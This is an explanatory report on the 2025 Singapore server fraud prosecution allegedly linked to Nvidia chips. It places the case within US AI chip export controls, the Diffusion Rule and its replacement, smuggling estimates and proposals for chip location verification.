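# The 2025 Singapore Nvidia server case and the enforcement of US export controls on AI chips

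## The arrests of February 2025 and the law behind them

On 27 February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had passed through the city-state on their way to Malaysia. The servers came from the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro, and Singapore's government thought they might contain advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's processors for artificial intelligence. The United States restricts the sale of those chips to China, so the case drew international attention as a possible example of how Chinese buyers get them through third countries. The charges are allegations until a court decides them, and nobody has shown publicly where the servers ended up.

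### What the US rules restrict

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its controls of 7 October 2022 set thresholds for a chip's total processing power and its interconnect speed, which is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Chips above both thresholds could no longer go to China, including Nvidia's best, the A100 and H100. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Nvidia then cut the interconnect speed to below the threshold, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the US government changed the thresholds to stop those sales as well.

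During that year-long delay, Chinese companies could legally buy an A800 or H800, so they had little reason to smuggle anything better. Industry sources told CSIS that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. The Singapore charges concern statements that the men allegedly made in 2023 and 2024.

The controls depend on where a chip goes and who is buying. An H100 cannot lawfully go to China, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. But in those years a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could generally buy the same chip without a licence. Anyone trying to get around the rules therefore needed a plausible company in a third country to buy the servers, tell the supplier they were for its own use, and then pass them on.

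A trading hub suits this well, because so many goods pass through it that one more consignment of servers bound for Malaysia would not stand out. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told Parliament that Singapore's trade is three times its gross domestic product and that thousands of international companies run regional or global headquarters there, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Sending goods through an intermediate country, known as transshipment, is lawful unless it breaks a control or relies on false statements.

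### Why suspicion fell on Singapore

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Its models were broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, and within days Nvidia lost more than US$600 billion of market value in a single session. People in Washington wanted to know which chips DeepSeek had used. *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (Lim, 2025) reports that the company and its parent said they had A100s and H800s, bought before the rules restricted each chip. US officials were looking into whether DeepSeek had also bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025). The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case allegedly linked to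 Nvidia* describes a January letter to National Security Adviser Mike Waltz in which American lawmakers singled out Singapore and called for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore.

The other reason for suspicion was the growth in Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore, which by Lim's figures rose from US$2.3 billion to US$23.7 billion in two years. Four percentages then circulated, often without any explanation of what they measured.

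| Share of Nvidia's revenue | Period | What it measures | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Three months to October 2024 | Sales billed to customers in Singapore | Minister Tan See Leng |
| Less than 1% | Three months to October 2024 | Goods physically shipped into Singapore | Minister Tan See Leng |
| 18% | Year to January 2025 | Sales billed to customers in Singapore | CSIS |
| 2% | Year to January 2025 | Sales with Singapore as the shipping location | CSIS |

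Tan, the second minister for trade and industry, attributed the gap between billing and delivery to a common business practice in which global companies centralise their invoices in one hub and have the goods sent elsewhere. His figure of below 1% does not contradict the 2% for the full year, because it covers a single quarter (Heijmans, 2025) and comes from Singapore's own checks.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) sorts revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of by billing address, and recalculates earlier years the same way. On that basis, customers from outside the United States, Taiwan and China (including Hong Kong) brought in only US$4.4 billion in the year to January 2025. At least US$19 billion of the Singapore billings must therefore have come from companies with headquarters in those three places, which fits Tan's explanation. The figures for China are less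 reassuring. Customers with Chinese headquarters accounted for US$25.0 billion, while billing addresses in China accounted for US$17.1 billion, according to Voronoi (2025), a data-visualisation site. Chinese companies therefore seem to have received about US$8 billion of Nvidia's invoices outside China. This is not evidence of a crime, because Nvidia had products it could lawfully sell them, and the accounts do not show which countries those invoices went to.

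None of these figures could show whether smuggling took place. A billing address does not show where the goods went. The delivery share looks tiny mainly because Nvidia is so large. Even 2% of US$130.5 billion is US$2.6 billion, several times the sum in the criminal case. Nvidia also sells many chips to server makers first, so a chip that reached Singapore inside a Dell or Super Micro machine may not have counted as a delivery to Singapore.

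### From the tip-off to the hearing of May 2025

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) reported that 22 individuals and companies were under investigation.

Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Two were Singaporeans, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, the chief executive and chief operating officer of a local technology company called Aperia Cloud Services. Prosecutors accused the two of conspiring in 2024 to tell a supplier, falsely, that its servers would go only to the authorised end users, meaning the people or companies that would actually use them. The third man, a Chinese national named Li Ming, allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that the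 end user would be Luxuriate Your Life, a company he controlled.

The first charge sheets did not identify the suppliers. On 6 March, according to Chua's (2025) court report, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, prosecutors amended the charge against Wei and Woon to name Dell and added a second fraud charge naming Super Micro, which was also the supplier in Li's case. Li also received a second charge, under the Computer Misuse Act, for allegedly accessing a bank account to move money for Luxuriate Your Life. Investigators had by then seized 42 phones and computers and were asking banks for records. Li's lawyer objected to a further eight days in custody, arguing that investigators could seek bank statements and foreign help without detaining his client. Prosecutors replied that Li might collude with others or contaminate the evidence, and the judge sided with the prosecution.

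A week later, on 13 March, prosecutors put the amount in Wei's and Woon's cases at about US$250 million and the amount in Li's at US$140 million, according to *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025). Most later accounts repeat the total, US$390 million, which is the value of the transactions, not a loss to Dell or Super Micro or the price of the chips alone. Prosecutors also said they believed that Wei had received an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus from a company in the case. *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (The Edge Malaysia, 2025) reported that Wei's lawyer wanted proof of the value of the alleged fraud and that police were checking whether other suppliers had similar cases.

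That day, the court offered bail of S$1 million to Li, S$800,000 to Wei and S$600,000 to Woon. All three were out on bail by the next hearing covered here, on 2 May (Alkhatib, 2025, *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore out on $1m*). The prosecution asked for twelve more weeks, saying the case was complex and Li could face more charges. The judge allowed eight, until 27 June. After prosecutors widened the case in 2026, Wei said through his lawyers that he would contest every charge, according to Singapore Law Watch.

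### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore's export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, follows lists agreed by groups of countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States imposed its chip controls unilaterally. Nine days before the charges, Tan told Parliament that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce unilateral controls, though it expects companies to take them into account where they apply (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). Balakrishnan explained the same day that some 200 countries could each issue export measures, and Singapore cannot be bound to police them all. He said it would, however, act on deception and false declarations.

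A company that openly sent restricted chips from Singapore to China, with accurate paperwork, would break American law but quite possibly no Singapore law. In practice hardly anyone could do this, because no careful supplier would sell to a buyer who admitted the plan. Buyers therefore usually have to lie to get the servers, and Singapore can prosecute them for lying.

The offence is fraud by false representation, under section 424B of the Penal Code, and it was new. It came into force on 28 July 2023, so if Li's charge rests on it, his alleged statement must date from the last five months of that year. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) traces its origin to schemes in which a victim is hard to identify. The ministry's example is the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, by banks that submitted false figures. For a case like this one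 the prosecution has to show three things:

- the accused made a false representation
- he did so fraudulently or dishonestly
- it was connected with a contract for goods or services

The prosecution does not have to show that the statement deceived anyone. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Penal Code Offence to Deal with Technologically Enabled and Complex Fraudulent* explains that the section focuses on the offender's culpability rather than the effect on the victim. The false statement also need not have been material, according to the text in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*. Honest business mistakes and ordinary contract disputes fall outside the offence. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

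If a buyer dishonestly named the wrong end user for the servers, the offence was complete when he made the statement. Prosecutors therefore do not need to prove a breach of US law, that the chips required a US licence, or that the servers reached China. The US rules explain the motive, since they are why a supplier asks about end users.

This charge spares prosecutors an argument about American regulations, but they still have to prove that the statement was false. The best evidence of that is where the servers went or were meant to go, so prosecutors have to trace the goods, and most of the evidence is outside Singapore.

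Official accounts also differ somewhat on who was deceived. The charges name Dell and Super Micro as the deceived parties. But when a reporter asked Home Affairs and Law Minister K Shanmugam on 3 March who had received the false statements, he referred to customs-related documents and declarations to Singapore's own agencies, which "would have been defrauded" if the stated destination was wrong. These would be separate false statements, and one could be proved without the other. Customs was investigating possible offences under its own statutes, but the charges heard in court up to May 2025 concerned the suppliers. In April, Singapore Customs sent companies a circular restating that they should take foreign export rules into account. The circular did not mention the prosecution, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*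 (2025).

### What Singapore knew on 3 March

Shanmugam's press conference is the fullest official account of the early case, and he was careful to indicate how certain he was of each point. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025) records him saying it was known that Dell and Super Micro supplied servers to Singapore-based companies and that the servers then went to Malaysia. He also said that the tip-off had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request.

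He described two further points as assessments: there may have been false representations about the final destination, and the servers may have contained items under US export controls. Asked about Nvidia, he said that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that he could not make a stronger claim. The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily, soon reported him as saying that they "likely" or "most likely" contained controlled items, which is stronger than what he said in the transcript.

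He did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination and had no figure for the number of servers. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, so Singapore had asked for help from the United States, because the suppliers were linked to it, and from Malaysia, because any record of an onward journey would be there. He said the final charges would depend on the information the two countries provided. Asked about new legislation, he said that Singapore had adequate laws and was enforcing them, but that no single country could deal with an international chain of events alone. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (November 2026) still named no destination beyond Malaysia.

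The link to DeepSeek came from the press. On the day of the charges, the Singapore broadcaster CNA said it understood that the cases concerned Nvidia chips allegedly moved from Singapore for DeepSeek's use. The Guardian Nigeria's *Singapore charges three for fraud reportedly linked to Nvidia chips* reproduces CNA's wording. Lim pointed out that CNA did not disclose how it knew. When a Bloomberg reporter asked Shanmugam whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, he answered that the servers had gone to Malaysia. He added that there was some basis for assuming they had travelled further, but that he did not want to speculate.

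CNA's report may be right, but it remains a single unsourced claim that the minister declined to confirm, and none of the fraud charges mentions China as a destination. Accounts written abroad soon omitted these caveats. CSIS's paper on DeepSeek described the three men as "accused of facilitating AI chip smuggling to China".

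## The case and the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025

Six weeks before the Singapore arrests, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could buy. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and Dawn (2025) reported that this delay gave the incoming Trump administration time to make changes. The arrests came in the middle of that period, so both defenders and critics of the rule could cite them.

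### How the rule worked

Until 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required licences for advanced chips mainly when they were going to China and other countries of concern, or to companies headquartered there. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it by different amounts for three groups of countries, usually called tiers.

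The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally keep buying without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The existing near-ban continued for the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country, including Singapore and Malaysia, was in the middle tier. BIS said it had chosen the top-tier countries based on whether their governments had measures to prevent diversion and whether their companies would use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied security.

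The limits for the middle tier used total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The chip counts in this table come from dividing those limits by the TPP of an H100, about 15,800. They agree with the figures from the White House (2025), which are for unspecified "advanced GPUs".

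| Provision | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | What the limit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cap | 790 million | 50,000 | Each middle-tier country, in total for 2025 to 2027 |
| National cap with security assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 | A country whose government reached an agreement with Washington |
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Each buyer, per calendar year |
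| Approved national operator | 5,064 million | 320,000 | Each approved company in each country, by 2027 |

Small orders did not count towards the national cap, and neither did the chips of approved data centre operators, which BIS called validated end users. The cap therefore applied mainly to buyers who wanted more than 1,700 chips a year and had no such approval.

To get approval, an operator had to meet security standards, disclose any dealings with the Chinese government or military, and pass a review by several US agencies. An approved operator's allowance began at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose every quarter until 2027. Companies from top-tier countries could apply for a broader approval to build data centres almost anywhere, as long as they kept no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside that tier and no more than 25% outside it in total.

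Much of the rule's reasoning concerned where companies would train the most powerful AI models. BIS set the allowances for approved national operators about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. BIS was also concerned about smuggling. It pointed to press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed, and argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let it see who was buying and where. According to Fortune (2025), National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the rules would make it hard for competitors "to use smuggling and remote access" to get around the controls.

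An end-user check stops smuggling only if somebody notices that the buyer is lying. A cap would limit how much a country's unapproved buyers could obtain even if the lie went undetected, and a smuggler who needed a large order would have to compete with honest customers for the same quota.

The rule's effect on the purchases in the Singapore case can only be estimated roughly, because Shanmugam had no figure for the number of servers. At around US$300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the US$140 million in Li Ming's case would buy about 3,700 chips, and the US$250 million in the case against Alan Wei and Aaron Woon about 6,700. If the servers were of that kind, a single company buying either quantity within a year would have needed a licence under the rule, and BIS would have seen the application before anything was shipped.

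But someone prepared to lie about the end user could also have divided the order among several companies, each buying fewer than 1,700 chips. The rule made this harder by excluding sales through distributors from the small-order exception, requiring each buyer to certify its total for the year, and requiring exporters to tell BIS about shipments larger than about 200 H100s. The certificate still depended on the buyer telling the truth, and the Singapore case is about false statements by buyers.

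### Congress and the arrests

The most prominent demands for tighter rules on Singapore also came before the arrests. On 2 January, before BIS had published the framework, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, supported it in the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025). On 29 January, after DeepSeek's release, they wrote to National Security Adviser Mike Waltz to ask for strict licensing requirements for countries like Singapore "absent a willingness to crack down on PRC transshipment through their territory" (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

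As evidence, they cited Singapore's 22% share of Nvidia's quarterly revenue and added that, according to Nvidia, most of the shipments behind that revenue went to users outside Singapore. They took this as a sign of a high risk of diversion, although a billing figure does little to distinguish smuggling from ordinary trade.

Their demand was conditional, and by the letter's standard, the arrests that Singapore's police made four weeks later should have counted in Singapore's favour. The committee still kept up the pressure. On 16 April it released a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) said the report exposed the company as a serious threat to national security. The two lawmakers also asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips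 since 2020. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reported that they singled out Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter", and that the products associated with Singapore went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not to China.

The committee cited a Reuters report about the arrests when it opened its investigation into Nvidia, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank. This connects the case to the investigation, but it does not establish that *DeepSeek Unmasked* relied on the case. FDD also says that the three men were arrested for violating US export controls after allegedly selling chips to DeepSeek. However, the charges are for fraud under Singapore law, and the link to DeepSeek comes from press reports. It is unclear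 whether the mistake began with FDD or the committee, but a reader in Washington would have thought that Singapore had confirmed far more than it had.

As the law firm Mintz (2025) summarises it, *DeepSeek Unmasked* makes general recommendations on export controls, including strengthening existing controls and creating incentives for industry insiders to report violations. The Singapore investigation is a reasonable argument for such incentives, since it began with an anonymous tip-off.

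### Did the rule push Singapore to act?

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper on DeepSeek, suggested in March 2025 that Singapore might be paying more attention to smuggling because it was unhappy about its place in the middle tier.

The rule makes this plausible because a government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could double its national cap, and measures against diversion were one of the two tests for the top tier. Singapore therefore had something to gain from a visible prosecution.

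Singapore says the investigation followed an anonymous tip-off, not an American request. If that is true, it rules out the simplest version of Allen's idea, in which Washington asked and Singapore complied. But the tip-off explains only how the police heard about the servers. Concern about Singapore's tier could still have affected the decisions to assign so many officers to the case and to have a minister hold a press conference about it.

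Allen's suggestion is best read as a guess about one motive among several, since he offered no evidence beyond the timing. Other explanations fit the timing just as well, because DeepSeek's release, the lawmakers' letter and the press reports about Singapore all fell within a few weeks. Later events also count slightly against his suggestion. The Commerce Department abandoned the tiers in May 2025, yet Singapore's prosecutors continued the case and widened it in 2026. This doesn't settle the matter, because Singapore still had other reasons to want good relations with Washington.

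### What the case implied for the caps

People who wanted limits on chip sales could say that the case showed how poorly the existing system prevented diversion. The arrests depended on a tip-off and came after the servers had left for Malaysia. They could argue that prosecution may punish the people responsible but does not bring the chips back, and that a cap would at least have limited the loss.

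Opponents of the rule could instead argue from the case that the US had no reason to impose a quota on Singapore, which had investigated without being asked even though it had no duty to enforce American controls. A quota would also have restricted Singapore's honest companies, and it might have made the government less willing to help.

Whether the threat of prison is enough to deter smugglers depends on how many similar schemes went undetected, which can't be determined from a single prosecution. The threat might be enough if there were very few such schemes, but arrests on this scale would hardly matter to smugglers if there were dozens.

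If the allegations are true, two groups of buyers separately obtained servers worth US$390 million by lying about who would use them. That is fairly strong evidence that suppliers' checks were inadequate, but weaker evidence for national caps, because the Diffusion Rule would also have relied on buyers' declarations for every order below 1,700 chips. Checking where the chips are after delivery would address this reliance on declarations more directly, and members of Congress proposed such checks in the Chip Security Act in May 2025.

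### The decision of 13 May 2025

The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before exporters had to comply. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its officials not to enforce the rule, the law firm Reed Smith (2025) reported. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would stifle American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS promised a much simpler replacement.

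Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. In January it wrote that the restrictions were "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for US security, Dawn reported. Dawn also reported the objection that the rule would hurt the US economy by ceding important markets to rivals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule's later replacement, describes protests from both industry and US partners and allies.

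These were arguments about cost, competitiveness and diplomacy. Neither the officials' published reasons nor Nvidia's objection depended on what had happened in Singapore.

On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One was a policy statement about using American chips to train AI models. Another concerned advanced Chinese chips, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that BIS now considered the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world a violation of US controls. The third was most relevant to the Singapore case because it gave companies warning signs of diversion to look for in their customers and transactions.

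Relying on warning signs leaves detection to the seller. A supplier in the position that Dell and Super Micro were allegedly in would have to question what a customer says about itself and be willing to lose a large order. This approach burdens honest buyers much less than a quota would, but the seller profits from the sale and usually can't see what happens to a server after delivery.

### Measures in Singapore and Malaysia

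Singapore's only general measure in this period was the customs circular of April 2025, which reminded companies to take foreign export rules into account. It created no new permit or offence.

Malaysia went further on 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips and told companies to give at least 30 days' notice. The rule covers the part of the journey that Singapore said it could not see. If servers like those in the case now left Malaysia without a permit, Malaysian authorities could act without first proving that someone had lied to a supplier in another country. Like any permit rule, this one depends on inspections to catch people who don't apply.

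The Singapore case was probably not the main reason for Malaysia's decision. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling concerns. The report gave Malaysia an immediate reason to show that it could control the trade itself. The draft did not become a rule in 2025, but both countries faced a US licence requirement by the end of 2026.

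### What replaced the rule

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the watchdog agency that works for Congress, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect on 12 May 2026, although many accounts say that the United States repealed it in May 2025. GAO noted that one version of the Commerce Department's press release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the other said it had "initiated" one. The department explained that it meant the beginning of a process. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

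The department had by then tried once to replace the rule. According to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The Diffusion Rule therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for a year and a half. In practice, a Singapore company without a Chinese parent could still generally buy advanced chips without a licence, as in 2023 and 2024.

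On 19 November 2026, BIS published an interim final rule that took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster, it formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the national caps. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips.

In their place, the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter must report the transactions. A local company like Aperia Cloud Services or Luxuriate Your Life, if it has no American parent, would now need a licence for purchases it could probably have made freely before.

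The rule's other main purpose is to control remote access. Chinese companies do not need to smuggle chips if they can rent them in foreign data centres. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US controls did not previously prohibit this. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

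The Singapore prosecution may have influenced the choice of countries, but the public explanations don't show that it did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions no smuggling case and focuses on remote computing. Morrison Foerster attributes the addition of the five countries to "diversion risks". In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had by then stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive.

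Whatever the reason, Singapore became subject to a licence requirement, which was much of what the two lawmakers had proposed in January 2025 for countries unwilling to crack down on transshipment. By the time the requirement applied to it, Singapore had been prosecuting the server case for 21 months.

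## Estimates of smuggling and proposals to verify where chips are

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They cited the Singapore arrests as part of their evidence in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

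### How CNAS reached its estimate

Grunewald and Fist had no shipping records to count, so they relied on four kinds of evidence. China has a long history of obtaining controlled American technology illegally, and the people involved have rarely faced penalties. Chinese developers also have a strong incentive to buy American chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

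These two points make smuggling likely but don't show its scale, which the paper estimates from press reports and online advertisements. Journalists had described individual deals, including one order of 2,400 H100s for US$120 million and another worth US$103 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for single cards. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying those averages by the total number of listings of each type gives roughly 100,000 chips, though Grunewald and Fist warn that the data are patchy and some of the listings are probably fake.

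The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The simulation models two routes into China.

| Route | Input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Many small sellers | Number of sellers | 38 to 150 |
| Many small sellers | Chips sold by each seller per month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | Number of companies | 1 to 10 |
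| Cloud companies acting as fronts | Chips bought by each company per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | Share of those chips diverted | 40% to 99% |

Grunewald and Fist estimated a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

At the geometric midpoints of the ranges used in the first route, 75 sellers moving 130 chips a month would sell about 117,000 a year, which is close to the published median. But the press reports suggest an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year, or 14,000 in total for 70 sellers. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 chips or more, and some sellers with orders for hundreds of chips a month. The total depends mostly on how typical those large deals were, which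 nobody outside the trade knows.

The estimate could be too low, because the biggest sales probably never appear on a public marketplace. The authors also concede that they modelled the ways smuggling could succeed but not the ways it could fail, which could make the estimate too high. If their range is right, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10%.

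### What the Singapore case adds to the estimate

The paper's summary lists the Singapore arrests among reports of large-scale smuggling to China, although nobody had shown publicly that the servers went beyond Malaysia. It rightly calls the three men suspects, since the charges were unproven. The main text dates the arrests to January 2025, a month too early, and says the servers contained Nvidia chips, although Shanmugam had said only that they might.

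Just before mentioning the arrests, Grunewald and Fist describe 18% of Nvidia's revenue as exports to Singapore and suggest that a reasonable share of those chips was really going to China. However, the percentage measures billing rather than exports, as Nvidia explains in a statement they cite in a footnote.

The case is decent evidence that buyers could obtain a large number of servers by lying about the end user, as alleged, but much weaker evidence that the chips reached China, which is what the CNAS estimate measures.

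Excluding the Singapore case would probably not change the estimate. The appendix does not list the case among the model's inputs, and the press investigations used for the typical order sizes date from 2023 and 2024, before the arrests.

The sums can still give a sense of scale. One order of 2,400 H100s for US$120 million works out at US$50,000 a chip. At that price, the US$390 million in the Singapore case would buy about 7,800 chips, or 6% of the median. The lower server price used above for the Diffusion Rule would give 10,400, or 7%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has said publicly which chips the servers held. Li's alleged false statement also dates from 2023, so only the US$250 million in Wei's and Woon's case, or about 5,000 chips, would count toward 2024.

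If smugglers took only 10,000 chips into China that year, the bottom of the range, the 5,000 chips in this one alleged scheme would account for half of them. It is unlikely that a single tip-off would have led Singapore's police to so large a share. Proof that the servers reached China would therefore make the lowest estimates harder to believe.

In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study, Harithas also concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because observers underestimate the variety of methods and how the risk grows when smugglers combine them. This conclusion is based on opportunities for evasion rather than a count of cases. Harithas recommends that BIS certify chip distributors and that approved shipping companies report any consignment that fails to arrive on time. Such a report would not have helped with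 the Singapore servers if they reached Malaysia on schedule and left later.

### How a chip can prove where it is

BIS has few people to check on chips after delivery. According to Grunewald and Fist, one US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the agency's enforcement budget was US$55 million in 2024. They proposed location verification, which would use the chips themselves for part of this checking.

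The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time between the two. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 km away. That rules out China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is more than 1,800 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 18 milliseconds. Even over a radio link, where signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, the limit would be 750 km.

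A slow connection can make a chip in Singapore look as if it might be in China. But a chip in China cannot appear to be in Singapore as long as the key stays secret, because nothing can make its reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow or missing reply is only a reason to investigate.

The method is much worse at telling nearby places apart. Johor Bahru, across the strait in Malaysia, is about 20 km from central Singapore, which adds only 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily hide that. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

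Grunewald and Fist suggested that chip designers add the feature through a firmware update and ask buyers to verify each chip within a month of shipping, then at regular intervals. If a large batch stopped responding, the designer would investigate and tell BIS.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Grunewald and Fist, it would have required location verification on restricted chips within six months. Exporters would have had to tell BIS when location checks no longer confirmed that a chip was outside the countries of concern.

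Moolenaar was among those who presented the House bill. His committee had already cited the Singapore arrests when it opened its investigation into Nvidia, so he will have known about the case, but that does not show that it prompted the bill. Grunewald and Fist discuss the case and the bill without connecting them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version and compares its deadlines with the original ones. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims legal expertise and wants the government to move faster, but the quoted passages support the main points.

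| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it, within two years of the assessment |

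The definition of a mechanism matters more than the deadlines. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough on their own. Although the bill began with location verification, it could therefore become law without requiring any chip to report its location.

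Under the broader reporting duty, companies would have to tell BIS whenever the mechanism failed to rule out that a chip had gone to a country of concern, or when they had evidence of tampering. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which makes sense because a missing reply can have many innocent causes. Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip.

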